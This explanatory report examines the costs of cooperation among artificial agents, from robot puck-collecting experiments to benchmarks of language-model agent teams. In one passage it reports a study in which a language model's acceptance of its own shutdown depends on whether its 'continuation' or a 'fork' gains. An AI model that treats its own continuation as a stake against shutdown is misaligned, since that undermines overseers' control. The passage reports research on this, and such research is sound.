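# When Cooperation Among Artificial Agents Does Harm: Costs, Side Effects, and the Roles of Self-Interest, Benevolence and Autonomy

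## What counts as cooperation, and who is it supposed to benefit?

A multi-agent system is a group of programs or robots, called agents, that each take in information and choose their own actions, and whose choices affect one another. Examples include warehouse robots sharing a floor and language models splitting a programming job. In the loosest sense, agents cooperate when they act to advance a shared goal or one another's goals. Designers usually want more cooperation because they assume that agents that help each other get more done.

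In 1996 a panel at the First UK Workshop on Foundations of Multi-Agent Systems questioned that assumption. The panel's report, *On cooperation in multi-agent systems* (Doran, Franklin and colleagues, 1997), lists six groups of questions. One group concerns whether cooperation is always beneficial or has costs that lead to adverse effects, and how autonomy, self-interest and benevolence affect the way agents cooperate. The panel did not settle these questions. Its members could not agree on what cooperation is, and most of the six-page report is about that disagreement.

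### Three definitions

Franklin's definition is the broadest. His typology divides multi-agent systems into those in which each agent pursues its own agenda independently and those in which cooperation is part of the agents' agenda. Independent agents don't cooperate if their agendas are unrelated, as when one filters email and another gathers information on the web. But they can also cooperate without intending to. Franklin's example is a set of robots that gather pucks. Each robot drives in a straight line until it meets an obstacle, then backs off and leaves in another direction. The robots look like a team to an observer, though each is only following its own rule. Agents that intend to cooperate can sometimes do so without communicating, like lionesses that watch and react to each other on a hunt. Others send signals on purpose, either to plan jointly or to negotiate, and negotiation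 involves some competition.

In Doran's account, agents cooperate if they share a goal that none could achieve alone and their actions tend to achieve it, as when two robots carry a large object. They also cooperate if their actions serve both their own goals and those of other agents. In his example, two robots build separate towers from different coloured bricks, and one passes the other a brick of the colour it needs. The goals may be implicit, so an observer can assign them to a machine that has no internal record of any goal.

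Norman argues for a much stricter definition, in which agents cooperate only if they act together for a common purpose and common benefit, and intend to act together. Two people who paint the same house, each unaware of the other, share a purpose but are not cooperating. A lorry driver who moves to the inside lane as a car comes up behind is not cooperating either, if he is only getting ready for his exit. The definition even excludes ordinary paid work. If an agent that has promised to design a computer network hires a second agent to survey the site, both gain, but only the first has the network as its goal, so Norman calls this a contract rather than cooperation. The same survey would count as cooperation if the two belonged to one organisation and did the job in pursuit of its goals.

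The field still uses both kinds of definition. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) studies puzzles on a grid crossed by coloured lasers. It counts a cooperative event whenever one agent blocks a laser of its own colour while an agent of another colour stands further down the beam, regardless of motive. By contrast, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) measures an agent's cooperative intelligence by how well it achieves goals that represent mutual gains, across many settings and partners.

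The answer to the panel's question depends largely on how cooperation is defined. If agents must aim at common benefit, as Norman requires, their cooperation can harm them only when they misjudge what will benefit them. Any other harm falls on outsiders, as in his example of two airlines that combine their routes and take revenue from a third. If cooperation must actually benefit the parties, they cannot lose by it. Doran's test is more useful for finding harm because it requires actions to serve goals but doesn't limit the resources they use. Two agents can reach a common goal and use more resources than it was worth to either. So it seems better to define cooperation as action that advances shared or mutual goals, and to assess its benefits case by case.

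### How help can defeat itself

Doran wanted a theory that would take a population of agents, their goals and their environment, and work out the best pattern of cooperation for them. It should also predict when cooperation fails. He had no such theory to offer, but he did list four types of failure, and the tower-building robots illustrate all of them:

1. No helpful action exists. Neither robot can move blocks of the other's colour.
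2. Helpful actions exist, but the agents cannot get the information they need. The robots can move the other colour but cannot detect it.
3. The agents have the means and the information, but whatever process selects their actions never selects a helpful one.
4. The agents do help, and side effects they had not considered make the help ineffective. The robots pass each other blocks, and the towers fail anyway because thinking about how to help took too much time.

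In the first three cases, the robots miss a gain but end up roughly where they would have been without each other, apart from any effort they wasted looking for a way to help. Only the fourth case matters for the panel's question, because there the agents would have done better to leave each other alone.

Suppose two robots are each building a tower of ten blocks. Working alone, each robot needs 20 seconds per block and finishes in 200 seconds. When they help each other, each block a robot receives saves it 8 seconds of fetching, but it spends 12 seconds working out which block the other robot needs and when to hand it over. Each block then takes 24 seconds and the tower takes 240. Both robots miss a 220-second deadline they would have met alone, even though each act of help saved the receiver 8 seconds.

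Doran's wording limits this fourth type to side effects that the agents have not considered and that make the cooperation ineffective. The first condition makes the failure a kind of miscalculation, since robots that had counted their own thinking time would have stopped. Under the second, the cooperation counts as successful if both towers go up on time, even if the traffic between them blocks a corridor that a third robot needs. None of Doran's four types covers the third robot's loss.

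### Self-interest, benevolence and autonomy

A self-interested agent considers only its own gains and losses, but it may still cooperate often when doing so benefits it. A benevolent agent also considers other agents' gains and losses, and helps without expecting anything in return. Autonomy is a separate property, the extent to which an agent chooses its own goals, plans and partners, including whether it may refuse a request.

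Early researchers working on groups of artificial agents, a field then known as distributed artificial intelligence, mostly assumed that agents were benevolent. In *Deals Among Rational Agents*, Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) complained that virtually everyone in the field assumed agents had identical or non-conflicting goals and would trade data and carry out any task on request. They named this the benevolent agent assumption. In a later account of his early work at Hebrew University, Rosenschein says the term was coined for the components of earlier systems "that had an assumed common interest".

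Rosenschein and Genesereth objected that the assumption leaves out most of the interesting cases. An automated secretary that arranges a meeting with another secretary has to represent its owner's wishes. Military vehicles from two allied armies share some aims and differ on others, and even enemies may both prefer to avoid a fight for the moment. Robots building a space station together share a single goal but can still clash over smaller things when fuel runs low or parts drift away. For such cases, Rosenschein and Genesereth proposed a bargaining procedure that doesn't require the agents to be benevolent. Each agent names the set of joint moves it would accept. If some moves appear in every agent's set, those moves form the deal, an arbiter picks one of them, and the agents must carry it out.

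*Multiagent Benevolence as a Societal Norm*, by Mohamed and Huhns, collects several incompatible uses of the word "benevolent". For Rosenschein and Genesereth, benevolent agents have common or non-conflicting goals. Durfee and colleagues objected that such agents are really selfish, since they act only to further their own interpretation of those goals. Jennings and Wooldridge called an agent benevolent if it helps whenever another agent asks. For Conte and Castelfranchi, a benevolent agent gives help that nobody has asked for or expects.

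The dispute over autonomy comes from these different uses. D'Inverno, Luck and Wooldridge argue that benevolent agents are not autonomous because they always try to do what others request. Mohamed and Huhns reply with the example of a driver who stops to drag a mattress off the road. Nobody told the driver to do this or would punish them for driving around it, so the act is both benevolent and free. Each side is right under its own definition of benevolence. An agent that must obey every request lacks autonomy, whether or not it considers anyone's interests, but an agent can give others' interests full weight and still be free to refuse their requests.

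Mohamed and Huhns's own definition requires that a benevolent act should not stop the helper from reaching its goals, so a driver with a heart-attack patient on board would leave the mattress where it is. That may be a sensible rule for designing agents, but as a definition it excludes cases where a benevolent agent ruins its own task by helping, which is one of the harms this report examines.

### A number for benevolence, and what an equilibrium is

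A single number can express how much an agent counts the others. Call it the benevolence weight, α, and let it run from 0 to 1. The agent then tries to maximise

own payoff + α × (sum of the other agents' payoffs).

At α = 0 it is purely self-interested. At α = 1 it counts every other agent exactly as much as itself.

The tower robots can again show what the weight does. Passing a block now takes 2 units of the passing robot's time and saves the receiver 3, including all thinking time. Each robot decides once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to pass a block or keep to its own work. The first number in each cell is robot A's payoff and the second is robot B's.

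| | B passes | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 1, 1 | −2, 3 |
| **A keeps** | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a combination of choices in which no agent would do better, by its own standard, if it alone changed its choice. For self-interested robots, "neither passes" is an equilibrium, because a robot that switches alone drops from 0 to −2. "Both pass" is not, because A can raise its payoff from 1 to 3 by keeping instead. So the two robots end up with nothing when each could have had 1. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of self-interest that leaves everyone worse off.

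If each robot gives the other's payoff a weight of α, a robot that passes a block loses 2 and counts the other's gain of 3 as 3α. It therefore passes only if α is more than 2/3. At α = 1/2, both robots still keep their blocks, as they would under pure self-interest. Above 2/3, "both pass" is the only equilibrium. Robots that can make binding promises, as Rosenschein and Genesereth's agents can, can also reach this outcome with α at zero, by agreeing to trade one block for another.

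Other games have more than one equilibrium. Suppose two robots each gain 3 if both lift a beam, a robot that lifts alone loses 1, and all other payoffs are 0. "Both lift" and "neither lifts" are both equilibria. The worse one, "neither lifts", remains an equilibrium even at α = 1, because a robot that starts lifting alone loses 1 and the other gains nothing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) applies a variant of the weight to the logarithms of payoffs and shows that mutual cooperation in a stag hunt stays an equilibrium at every weight from 0 to 1. This result doesn't determine which equilibrium the robots will reach.

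Readers who compare papers should check the formula, because papers use different ones. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, have each agent weigh its own cost by 1 − α and the group's cost by α. This is equivalent to the formula above when the group's cost is the sum of everyone's costs. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, instead add a multiple of the group's total to each agent's own payoff, and look for the smallest multiple that turns a best joint outcome into an equilibrium. For the block-passing game, that multiple is 2. An agent that adds twice the total to its own payoff counts itself three times and the other twice, so it again values the other at two thirds of itself. Chen and colleagues attribute a third version to Caragiannis and colleagues, in which the agent weighs its own cost by 1 − ξ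 and everyone else's by ξ. Under these three formulas, an "altruism level" of 0.5 would mean that an agent counts others at a half, a third and the full value of itself, respectively.

Chen and colleagues also measure the group's performance using the original costs, not the costs as altruistic agents perceive them. If they used the perceived costs, a change in α would change the group's score even if every agent behaved exactly as before.

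Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, tried to measure this weight in three language models. They placed the models in a simulated economy where each must earn credits to pay for its upkeep and shuts down if its balance falls below zero. The models chose between packages that gave different numbers of credits to themselves and to another model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol valued the other's credits as highly as its own (in effect, α = 1) if the prompt described the other as its "continuation", its "fork" or a model with similar goals, and valued them less otherwise. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gave nearly every partner equal weight.

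Perrault and Wilder stress that generous choices alone do not prove benevolence, because a self-interested agent may give now in the hope of getting something back. So they varied the circumstances. When the prompt said that future partners would see the model's choices, GPT-5.6 Sol gave others' credits more weight, which points to concern for reputation, while Claude Fable 5.1 hardly changed. Another result is harder to explain by self-interest. GPT-5.6 Sol would often accept its own shutdown if its "continuation" received 10,000 extra credits, but almost never if a "fork" did, although the two descriptions were otherwise identical. A weight that changes with one word of the prompt is hardly a fixed trait, and Perrault and Wilder doubt that their figures would apply in other settings.

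### Four accounts and a baseline

The block-passing game shows that there are several answers to the question of who cooperation is supposed to benefit. Much of the disagreement about harmful cooperation comes from confusing these answers, so it is important to distinguish four accounts.

The helper's account records how helping affects the helper. If A passes a block and B does not, A's account stands at −2. The parties' account records whether anyone in the arrangement ends up worse off. A one-sided pass fails on this account because A loses 2, while an exchange of blocks succeeds because each robot gains 1. The group's account adds the payoffs together, which economists call social welfare. A one-sided pass succeeds on this account, since A's loss of 2 and B's gain of 3 add up to 1. The outsiders' account covers anyone whom the joint action affects but who had no part in agreeing to it.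 If the exchange delays a third robot, which loses 4 as a result, the two parties gain 2 between them but the three robots together lose 2.

All of these numbers are differences from a situation where neither robot passes a block. A claim that cooperation helps or harms means little until the comparison is explicit. Doldi, Frittelli and Maggis (2026) make it explicit in *When cooperation is beneficial to all agents*, which studies investors who can exchange risks with one another. They call an exchange beneficial if no agent expects to do worse than it could by trading alone as well as possible in its own market, and at least one expects to do better. The test excludes plain transfers of cash, where one agent's gain is another's loss. It can admit exchanges of risk, even though the payments still sum to zero, because agents differ in their other holdings, how much they fear a loss and what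 they believe will happen. But each agent judges by its own expectations, so an exchange that passes the test can still turn out badly.

For a team, the corresponding yardstick is the solo baseline, which is what one agent would achieve alone with the same information and resources. People tend to forget the resources. Two robots that finish a job in 60 minutes have used 120 robot-minutes, so a fair comparison gives a single robot 120 minutes. Similarly, a team of language models that beats one short attempt by a single model may still lose to that model when the single model has the team's whole computing budget.

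## Why does working together cost something even when all agents want the same thing?

Agents with identical goals still have to fit their actions together, even though they have nothing to bargain over and no reason to cheat. Coordination cost is the time, messages and computation they use in doing so, plus any accuracy they lose. It is easiest to see in a team whose members want the same result, because none of it can come from a conflict of interest.

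### A 120-minute job

Suppose a job takes one agent 120 minutes. A team of n agents can split it evenly, but each agent loses 3 minutes to each of its partners through messages, waiting or getting out of the way. The team finishes in

T(n) = 120/n + 3(n − 1) minutes.

| Agents | Work per agent (min) | Coordination per agent (min) | Job finished after (min) | Total agent-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
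| 1 | 120 | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 60 | 3 | 63 | 126 |
| 6 | 20 | 15 | 35 | 210 |
| 12 | 10 | 33 | 43 | 516 |
| 40 | 3 | 117 | 120 | 4,800 |

Going from five agents to six cuts each agent's share of the work by 4 minutes and adds 3 minutes of coordination, so the team finishes a minute sooner. A seventh agent would cut the share by less than 3 minutes and still add 3, so a team of six is fastest. Forty agents take as long as one, and more than forty take longer.

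To find this break-even size in general, write J for the job time and c for the cost per partner. A team matches a single agent when

J/n + c(n − 1) = J.

Subtracting J/n from both sides gives c(n − 1) = J(n − 1)/n. For any team of two or more, dividing by n − 1 gives the break-even size, n = J/c, which here is 120/3 = 40. The best size is roughly the square root of this, about 6.3. Halving the cost per partner would double the break-even size to 80 but raise the best size only to nine.

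The last column of the table matters when comparing the team with a single agent. The six agents finish 85 minutes sooner than one agent would, but they use 90 more agent-minutes. Under this formula, every team uses more labour than a single agent, so a team's only possible advantage is speed.

These results depend on three assumptions. One is that the whole job can be divided. If one agent has to do 30 of the 120 minutes while the others wait, the break-even size falls to 90/3 = 30, and the shortest possible time rises from 35 minutes to 60.

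Each agent also has to spend time coordinating with every partner. If a single 3-minute briefing were enough for a team of any size, extra agents would always speed up the job, but by less and less, a pattern economists call diminishing returns. If agents instead reported through a hierarchy, so that each doubling of the team added 3 minutes, 32 agents would finish in under 19 minutes.

The formula also fixes the time lost per partner at 3 minutes, however large the team gets. That assumption is doubtful for robots that share a floor, since crowding makes each encounter harder to resolve.

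### Where the time and accuracy go

Messages take time to send and read, and an agent that needs an answer has to wait for it. Goldberg and Matarić, in *Robust Behavior-Based Control for Distributed Multi-Robot Collection Tasks*, programmed four real robots to take turns delivering metal pucks to one corner. A robot that found a puck switched off its motors and listened for about 6 seconds to learn what the others were doing. If no other robot was delivering, it announced that it wanted to, then waited about 10 seconds more in case a higher-ranking robot wanted the same. Each delivery therefore began with at least 16 seconds of standing still, even when the way was clear. The robots also had to treat a long radio silence as a breakdown, because otherwise one failed robot could have kept the rest waiting indefinitely.

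Rybski, Larson and colleagues found in *Communication strategies in Multi-Robot Search and Retrieval* that more complex communication did not necessarily make their real robots faster, though it tended to make their performance less variable. That consistency may still justify the added complexity if a job has a strict deadline.

Agents that send fewer messages risk doing the same work twice. Suppose six agents each pick one of six tasks at random, without telling the others. On average they cover only about four tasks, and the effort of about two agents is wasted. Similarly, when two robots collecting objects head for the same puck, the slower one makes a wasted trip.

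Agents can also send shorter messages, but then they lose information. Suppose two scouts help to choose one of three building sites. One scores the sites for power and the other for water:

| Site | Power | Water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Y | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Z | 1 | 10 | 11 |

If each scout reports only its favourite, the coordinator hears about X and Z and never considers Y, the best site. Both scouts report honestly and correctly, but the coordinator misses Y because neither scout can know which of its details will matter when combined with the other's. A hierarchy that saves time on messages has this weakness at every level where one agent summarises for another.

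Mistaken messages can also do harm, even if the sender means well. In the 1980s Victor Lesser, Daniel Corkill and Edmund Durfee studied this in simulated networks of computers that tracked vehicles. Each computer had sensor data from part of the area and sent tentative conclusions to the others. A mistaken conclusion could draw the receiver away from better work of its own, an effect the researchers called distraction. A correct message can also distract the receiver if it leads it to repeat work the sender has already done.

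*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, that had to agree on a route across a seven-by-seven street map. Only one copy could see the walls. It swapped rows and columns when listing the walls, so a wall at (3,1) became (1,3). The other copy corrected some coordinates but never questioned the list of walls, which it could not check against its own map. The false walls shaped the route they agreed on.

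### Robots in each other's way

Robots also compete for space. In Goldberg and Matarić's experiment, four robots worked in an 11-by-14-foot enclosure with 27 pucks, and a trial ended when 14 pucks had reached Home. At first each robot acted independently, and the robots often collided near Home when several tried to deliver at once. Goldberg and Matarić then tried two remedies. One was the turn-taking by radio described above, and the other divided the territory so that three robots dropped their pucks at a line near Home and the fourth carried them the rest of the way. They ran five trials of each arrangement.

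| Arrangement | Average time (s) | Average collisions | Collisions per 100 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 549 | 16.4 | 3.0 |
| Turn-taking | 1,081 | 12.6 | 1.2 |
| Split territory | 1,447 | 20 | 1.4 |

Both remedies reduced collisions near Home, as intended, but made the team much slower. Turn-taking prevented about a quarter of all collisions but nearly doubled the time the team took. Splitting the territory took more than two and a half times as long as leaving the robots alone and produced more collisions in total, partly because the robots worked longer. Both remedies lowered the number of collisions per second, so either would have looked better than leaving the robots alone if that were the only measure.

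Five trials per arrangement is a small sample, though the differences were statistically significant. Turn-taking might still be the right choice for fragile robots. But the experiment shows that a rule for avoiding interference can waste more time than the interference itself. It compares three ways of running the same four robots, so it doesn't show whether one robot alone would have been slower.

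That comparison requires varying the number of robots. In some earlier experiments, each additional robot helped a little, while in others output fell once the group passed a certain size. In *A study of mechanisms for improving robotic group performance*, Rosenfeld, Kaminka and colleagues (2008) tried to explain this difference by simulating groups of 1 to 30 robots. Each group had nine minutes to bring pucks to a single home base, with 40 pucks on the field. The researchers compared seven ways of handling collisions, running 100 trials for each method and group size, or 21,000 in all.

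One of the seven methods let robots pass through each other, which is physically impossible. Only these "ghost" robots kept collecting more pucks as the group grew to 30. With every other method, output peaked and then fell, often steeply. In the method called Aggression, robots that came close to each other chose at random between pushing on and backing off. Its output peaked at an average of 30.84 pucks with 13 robots.

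In an earlier version of the experiment, described in *A Study of Scalability Properties in Robotic Teams*, Rosenfeld, Kaminka and Kraus report that robots with no method for handling collisions did best in groups of three, which collected 20.94 pucks on average. Groups of ten collected only 8.58, and the largest groups collected about four. Ten ghosts, by comparison, collected 35.62. With most methods, a robot working alone collected between 10 and 11 pucks, which is more than the ten robots collected together when they kept blocking each other.

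Collisions alone do not explain the losses, since Aggression robots almost never collided and still became less productive in large groups. So Rosenfeld and colleagues measured everything a robot spent on dealing with its teammates, including time spent avoiding a collision beforehand and recovering from it afterwards. If a robot spends several resources, such as time and fuel, the coordination cost of robot i is a weighted sum,

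Cᵢ = P₁Cᵢ¹ + P₂Cᵢ² + … + PₜCᵢᵗ,

where Cᵢʲ is the amount of resource j that the robot spends on coordination, and the weights P add up to 1. With time as the only resource, this cost had an average correlation of −0.94 with the number of pucks collected. With fuel as the only resource the correlation was −0.95, but the ranking of the methods changed. Methods that reacted only after robots had stopped moving became the best ones for medium-sized groups, although they had never been best when time was the limit.

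The strong correlation is less surprising than it looks, because each trial lasted 540 seconds and avoiding teammates left less time to collect pucks. The figure shows how the robots spent their time, but not what would happen if they had less reason to get in each other's way.

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested this by removing the bottleneck. They let robots deposit each puck on the spot instead of carrying it to the home base, and left the field, the pucks and the number of trials unchanged. With every method, larger groups now collected more, up to 30 robots. This is better evidence that competition for the home base caused the decline, although removing the trips home also made the job easier. In a second test, robots searching for the way out of a small room also got slower beyond a certain group size, but this stopped when the researchers enlarged the room and widened the exit. *Mathematical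 model of foraging in a group of robots* shows in a model that when robots only collect objects and do not deliver them, the group as a whole also does better as it grows.

Too much coordination is also wasteful. One method made robots back away from each other for 50 seconds after a near-collision. It was the best method for 30 robots, but in small groups it kept them away from the home base unnecessarily. Another method reduced the number of pucks collected by about two even when a robot worked alone, because the robot sometimes mistook slowing down to pick up a puck for being stuck. Robots that adjusted their method to how often they met others did better than robots with any fixed method. As in the 120-minute example, there is a best team size, but with real bodies the loss per partner depends on the space, the coordination method and the number of robots already there.

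### Why a team cannot beat an ideal single agent

Some of these costs come from crowding, but the two scouts in the building-site example went wrong without any crowding, because each knew only part of the facts. The economist Jacob Marschak developed a general theory of such cases in *Elements for a theory of teams* (1955). In this theory, a team is a group whose members share one payoff but have different information. Sun and colleagues build on Marschak's work and prove that two agents with split information can never do better on average than an ideal single agent that has all of it.

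The proof takes four steps:

1. Call the full situation x. One agent sees the part v₁(x) and the other sees v₂(x).
2. The agents exchange messages under any procedure they like and settle on an answer. Whatever they write to each other, their answer can depend only on v₁(x), v₂(x) and chance.
3. A single agent that sees x knows both parts, so it could give exactly the same answers with the same probabilities.
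4. An ideal single agent uses the best of all possible rules for choosing an answer from x. The team's rule is one of those, so the ideal agent's expected score is at least as high.

If U(x, a) is the score for answer a in situation x, Π is the team's procedure and π is any rule available to the single agent, then

max over π of E[U(x, π(x))] ≥ E[U(x, Π(v₁(x), v₂(x)))].

With the three building sites, a single agent that sees all six scores picks Y and gets 16. The scouts can match this by reporting every score, but they cannot get more than 16 however they communicate. They fall short whenever their messages leave out something that matters, or when they misread each other, as the two copies did with the map. The proof doesn't count the time spent on communication, which would put the team further behind.

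This bound compares the team with an agent that has all the information, so it doesn't show that a member with only a share of the information would do better alone. A scout that sees only the power scores would choose X and get 11, but it would gain 5 more by joining a partner who shares the water scores in full.

### Why real teams can still win

The ideal agent in the proof gets all the information without effort, remembers all of it and always finds the best answer. Real agents have limited time, memory and reach. If the 120-minute job is due in an hour, a single agent fails however well it works, while six agents finish with 25 minutes to spare. Two robots can carry an object that neither could lift alone. When information starts out in different places, collecting it for a single agent also takes time and messages.

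Even when a single agent has all the information, it may use it badly. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, teams of language models usually lost accuracy, but two of the eleven models tested did slightly better in pairs than alone on one family of puzzles. These gains don't contradict the theorem, because neither model was an ideal decision-maker on its own.

Doubling the number of agents can sometimes more than double the speed of the work. Suppose a single agent spends 40 of the 120 minutes walking between two ends of a building. If two agents do the job, with one stationed at each end, neither has to walk. They split the remaining 80 minutes of work, lose 3 minutes each to coordination and finish in 43 minutes, almost 2.8 times as fast as one agent. Computer scientists call this superlinear speedup, and it can happen when data too large for one machine's fast memory fit into the combined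 memory of several.

This team also uses less labour than a single agent, which no team could do under the original formula. It needs 86 agent-minutes where one agent needs 120, because working together removes 40 minutes of work from the job and adds only 6 agent-minutes of coordination. If coordination took each agent 20 minutes, the team would save no labour, though it would still finish in half the time.

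## When does a team of language-model agents do worse than a single agent?

A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads its instructions, chooses a step, uses a tool such as a web search or a code editor, reads the result and chooses again. A single agent keeps all of these steps in one record, while each member of a team keeps its own record and can share information with the others only by writing messages.

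Whether a team does better or worse than a single agent depends largely on what is divided among its members. Each agent may do part of the work, each may hold part of the information so that none can finish alone, or all may answer the same question. Recent experiments have tested all three arrangements and found teams that did worse than a single agent in each.

### Dividing the work

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on six benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They used nine models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano from OpenAI, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro from Google, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5 from Anthropic. Each model worked in five arrangements, or architectures:

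- Single: one agent does the whole task.
- Independent: three agents work separately and never exchange messages. A last step joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
- Centralised: a lead agent, the orchestrator, divides the task among three others, checks what they send back and can start further rounds, up to five in all. The three do not write to each other.
- Decentralised: three agents with no leader debate for three rounds and settle on a common answer.
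- Hybrid: an orchestrator leads, but the agents below it can also write to each other.

Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 3.7 before the researchers could run it on two of the benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, architecture and benchmark. The table shows the average score of single agents, and how far above or below it independent and centralised teams scored.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralised |
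|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | Find facts across many websites | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Terminal-Bench | Carry out jobs on a command line | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Finance Agent | Answer an analyst's questions | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair faults in real software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| PlanCraft | Craft items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
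| WorkBench | Handle email, calendars and records | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |

All changes given here are relative to the single agent's score. A centralised team raised the finance score by 80.8%, from 34.9% to 63.1%, and independent agents lowered the Minecraft score by 70.0%, from 56.8% to 17.0%. Decentralised teams did best on the websites (+9.2%) and the office tasks (+5.6%). Every kind of team did worse than the single agent on Minecraft, and the best of them, the hybrid, scored 39.1% lower. The average change over all benchmarks and team types was −0.3%.

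Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, so each result for a single model and architecture has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

The transcripts show why the results for finance and Minecraft differed so much. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the item in three steps. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, a second to check the inventory and a third to craft the item. The recipe took one step to find and every agent could already see the inventory, so giving the first two jobs to separate agents only added messages. On a finance question about a merger, by contrast, one agent could read the news and regulations while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect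 on operations. None had to wait for the others, and each could study its material in more depth than a single agent covering everything in turn.

### Did the single agents have the same budget?

Kim and colleagues report that they matched all architectures at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt (a token is a word or part of a word). But judging by other figures in the same paper, the budgets seem to have been unequal. A single agent could take at most 10 steps, while a decentralised team could take 27, with three agents each taking three steps in each of three rounds. The average number of turns was 7.2 for single agents, 26.1 for decentralised teams, 27.7 for centralised ones and 44.3 for hybrids. Single agents and centralised teams also had almost equal success rates, but single agents achieved about three times as many successes per token, so the two can't have used the same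 total number of tokens.

If teams did get more computation, their losses are more striking and their finance gain is harder to interpret. A single agent allowed 27 steps instead of 10 might have closed part of the gap in finance.

Turns also rose faster than team size. Kim and colleagues fitted the formula

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

for n agents, which gives about 69 turns for a team of six and 157 for a team of ten. This growth is a little milder than in the 120-minute job, where total coordination time rose almost with the square of team size. When the researchers varied the team size from one to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked earlier.

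### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also looked for a rule that would tell a designer when to use a team. They fitted a formula with 20 coefficients to all 260 results. Apart from a small term for duplicated work, the effect of adding agents in this formula is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × z,

where z is how far the single agent's score lies above the average, in standard deviations. The effect is positive while z is below 0.040/0.236 = 0.17 and negative above it. Converted back to an ordinary score, 0.17 is about 45%. Hence the paper's best-known claim, that more agents make results worse once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time.

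A plausible reason for such a threshold is that a team can add little to an agent that already solves most tasks, but still has to spend effort on coordination. The rule also held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. It fits the benchmark averages less well. Decentralised teams improved on single agents on the office tasks, even though single agents scored 62.9%. On the command line, single agents scored only 34.4%, but centralised teams did much worse.

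The statistics behind the threshold are weak too. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the crossing point could be well above or below 45%. The 0.236 is not significant at the usual 0.05 level once Kim and colleagues account for the similarity of results from the same benchmark, which makes 260 combinations less informative than 260 unrelated experiments. This correction raises the p-value from 0.004 to 0.105.

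They nevertheless call this saturation effect their most robust finding, because the coefficient for the single agent's score passes the corrected test. That coefficient shows only that scores tend to be higher on tasks where single agents score higher, which would be true even if adding agents never did harm. It seems safer to treat 45% as a rule of thumb drawn from six benchmarks.

The full formula explains only about 37% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.373) on combinations held back from the fitting. A much simpler formula, with only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36%, so all the measurements of messages, overhead and errors together added about one percentage point. The full formula is better at ranking architectures than at predicting scores, and it picked the best one for 87% of the held-back combinations. But for three newer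 models it always ranked the hybrid first, although the hybrid was never the best.

### What "17 times the errors" means

The same paper reports that independent teams amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, against 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for centralised ones. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks, which is 1.18 times the 53.4% failure rate of single agents, so the 17.2 figure can't mean that they gave 17 times as many wrong answers.

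The larger figures come from logs of the agents' work, and Kim and colleagues use them to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. This estimate did not help predict scores once they accounted for the other measurements (p = 0.658). The ordering still makes sense, because independent agents never see each other's mistakes and nobody removes them before the last step joins the outputs.

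A simple calculation shows how much checking matters. Suppose three agents each do one part of a job and get it wrong 10% of the time. If nobody checks, all three parts are right 73% of the time (0.9³). An orchestrator that catches and repairs half of the mistakes raises this to 86% (0.95³). If all three agents instead do the whole of a small job and take a majority vote, the vote is right 97% of the time, provided their mistakes are unrelated. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain from voting is smaller. The independent teams had neither a checker nor a vote, so they are a weak example of what separate agents can do.

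Checking changed what kind of errors remained. Single agents lost track of an earlier fact in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, and centralised teams in 8.3%. But teams also made errors that a single agent cannot make, such as misreading another agent's message or giving two agents conflicting tasks. These errors occurred in 1.8% of cases in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, where agents received instructions from a coordinator and messages from each other.

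Kim and colleagues draw on *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) to sort such errors. In that paper, Cemri and colleagues identify 14 ways these teams fail, in three groups: faults in how the task is specified, misalignment between agents, and poor verification of the result. Assigning an agent to check a visible inventory, as the Minecraft team did, is a specification fault. Better messages would not have helped that team, since the agent had nothing useful to report.

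### Dividing the information

In the studies of finance and Minecraft, a single agent could have looked up anything the team found. Sun and colleagues, who proved that a team cannot beat an ideal fully informed agent (see the previous section), also tested pairs of agents that each hold half of the facts. They wrote programs to generate 32 kinds of puzzle and split each puzzle into two partial views. The two views together contain the whole puzzle, and solving it requires information from both. In a maze, for example, each agent sees about half of the squares.

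In the solo condition, one agent gets the whole puzzle, answers and has one chance to revise. In the paired condition, two copies of the same model get one view each and exchange messages until one of them ends the conversation, up to a limit of 50 exchanges. A program scores the answer from 0 to 1. The collaboration tax is then

tax = solo score − paired score.

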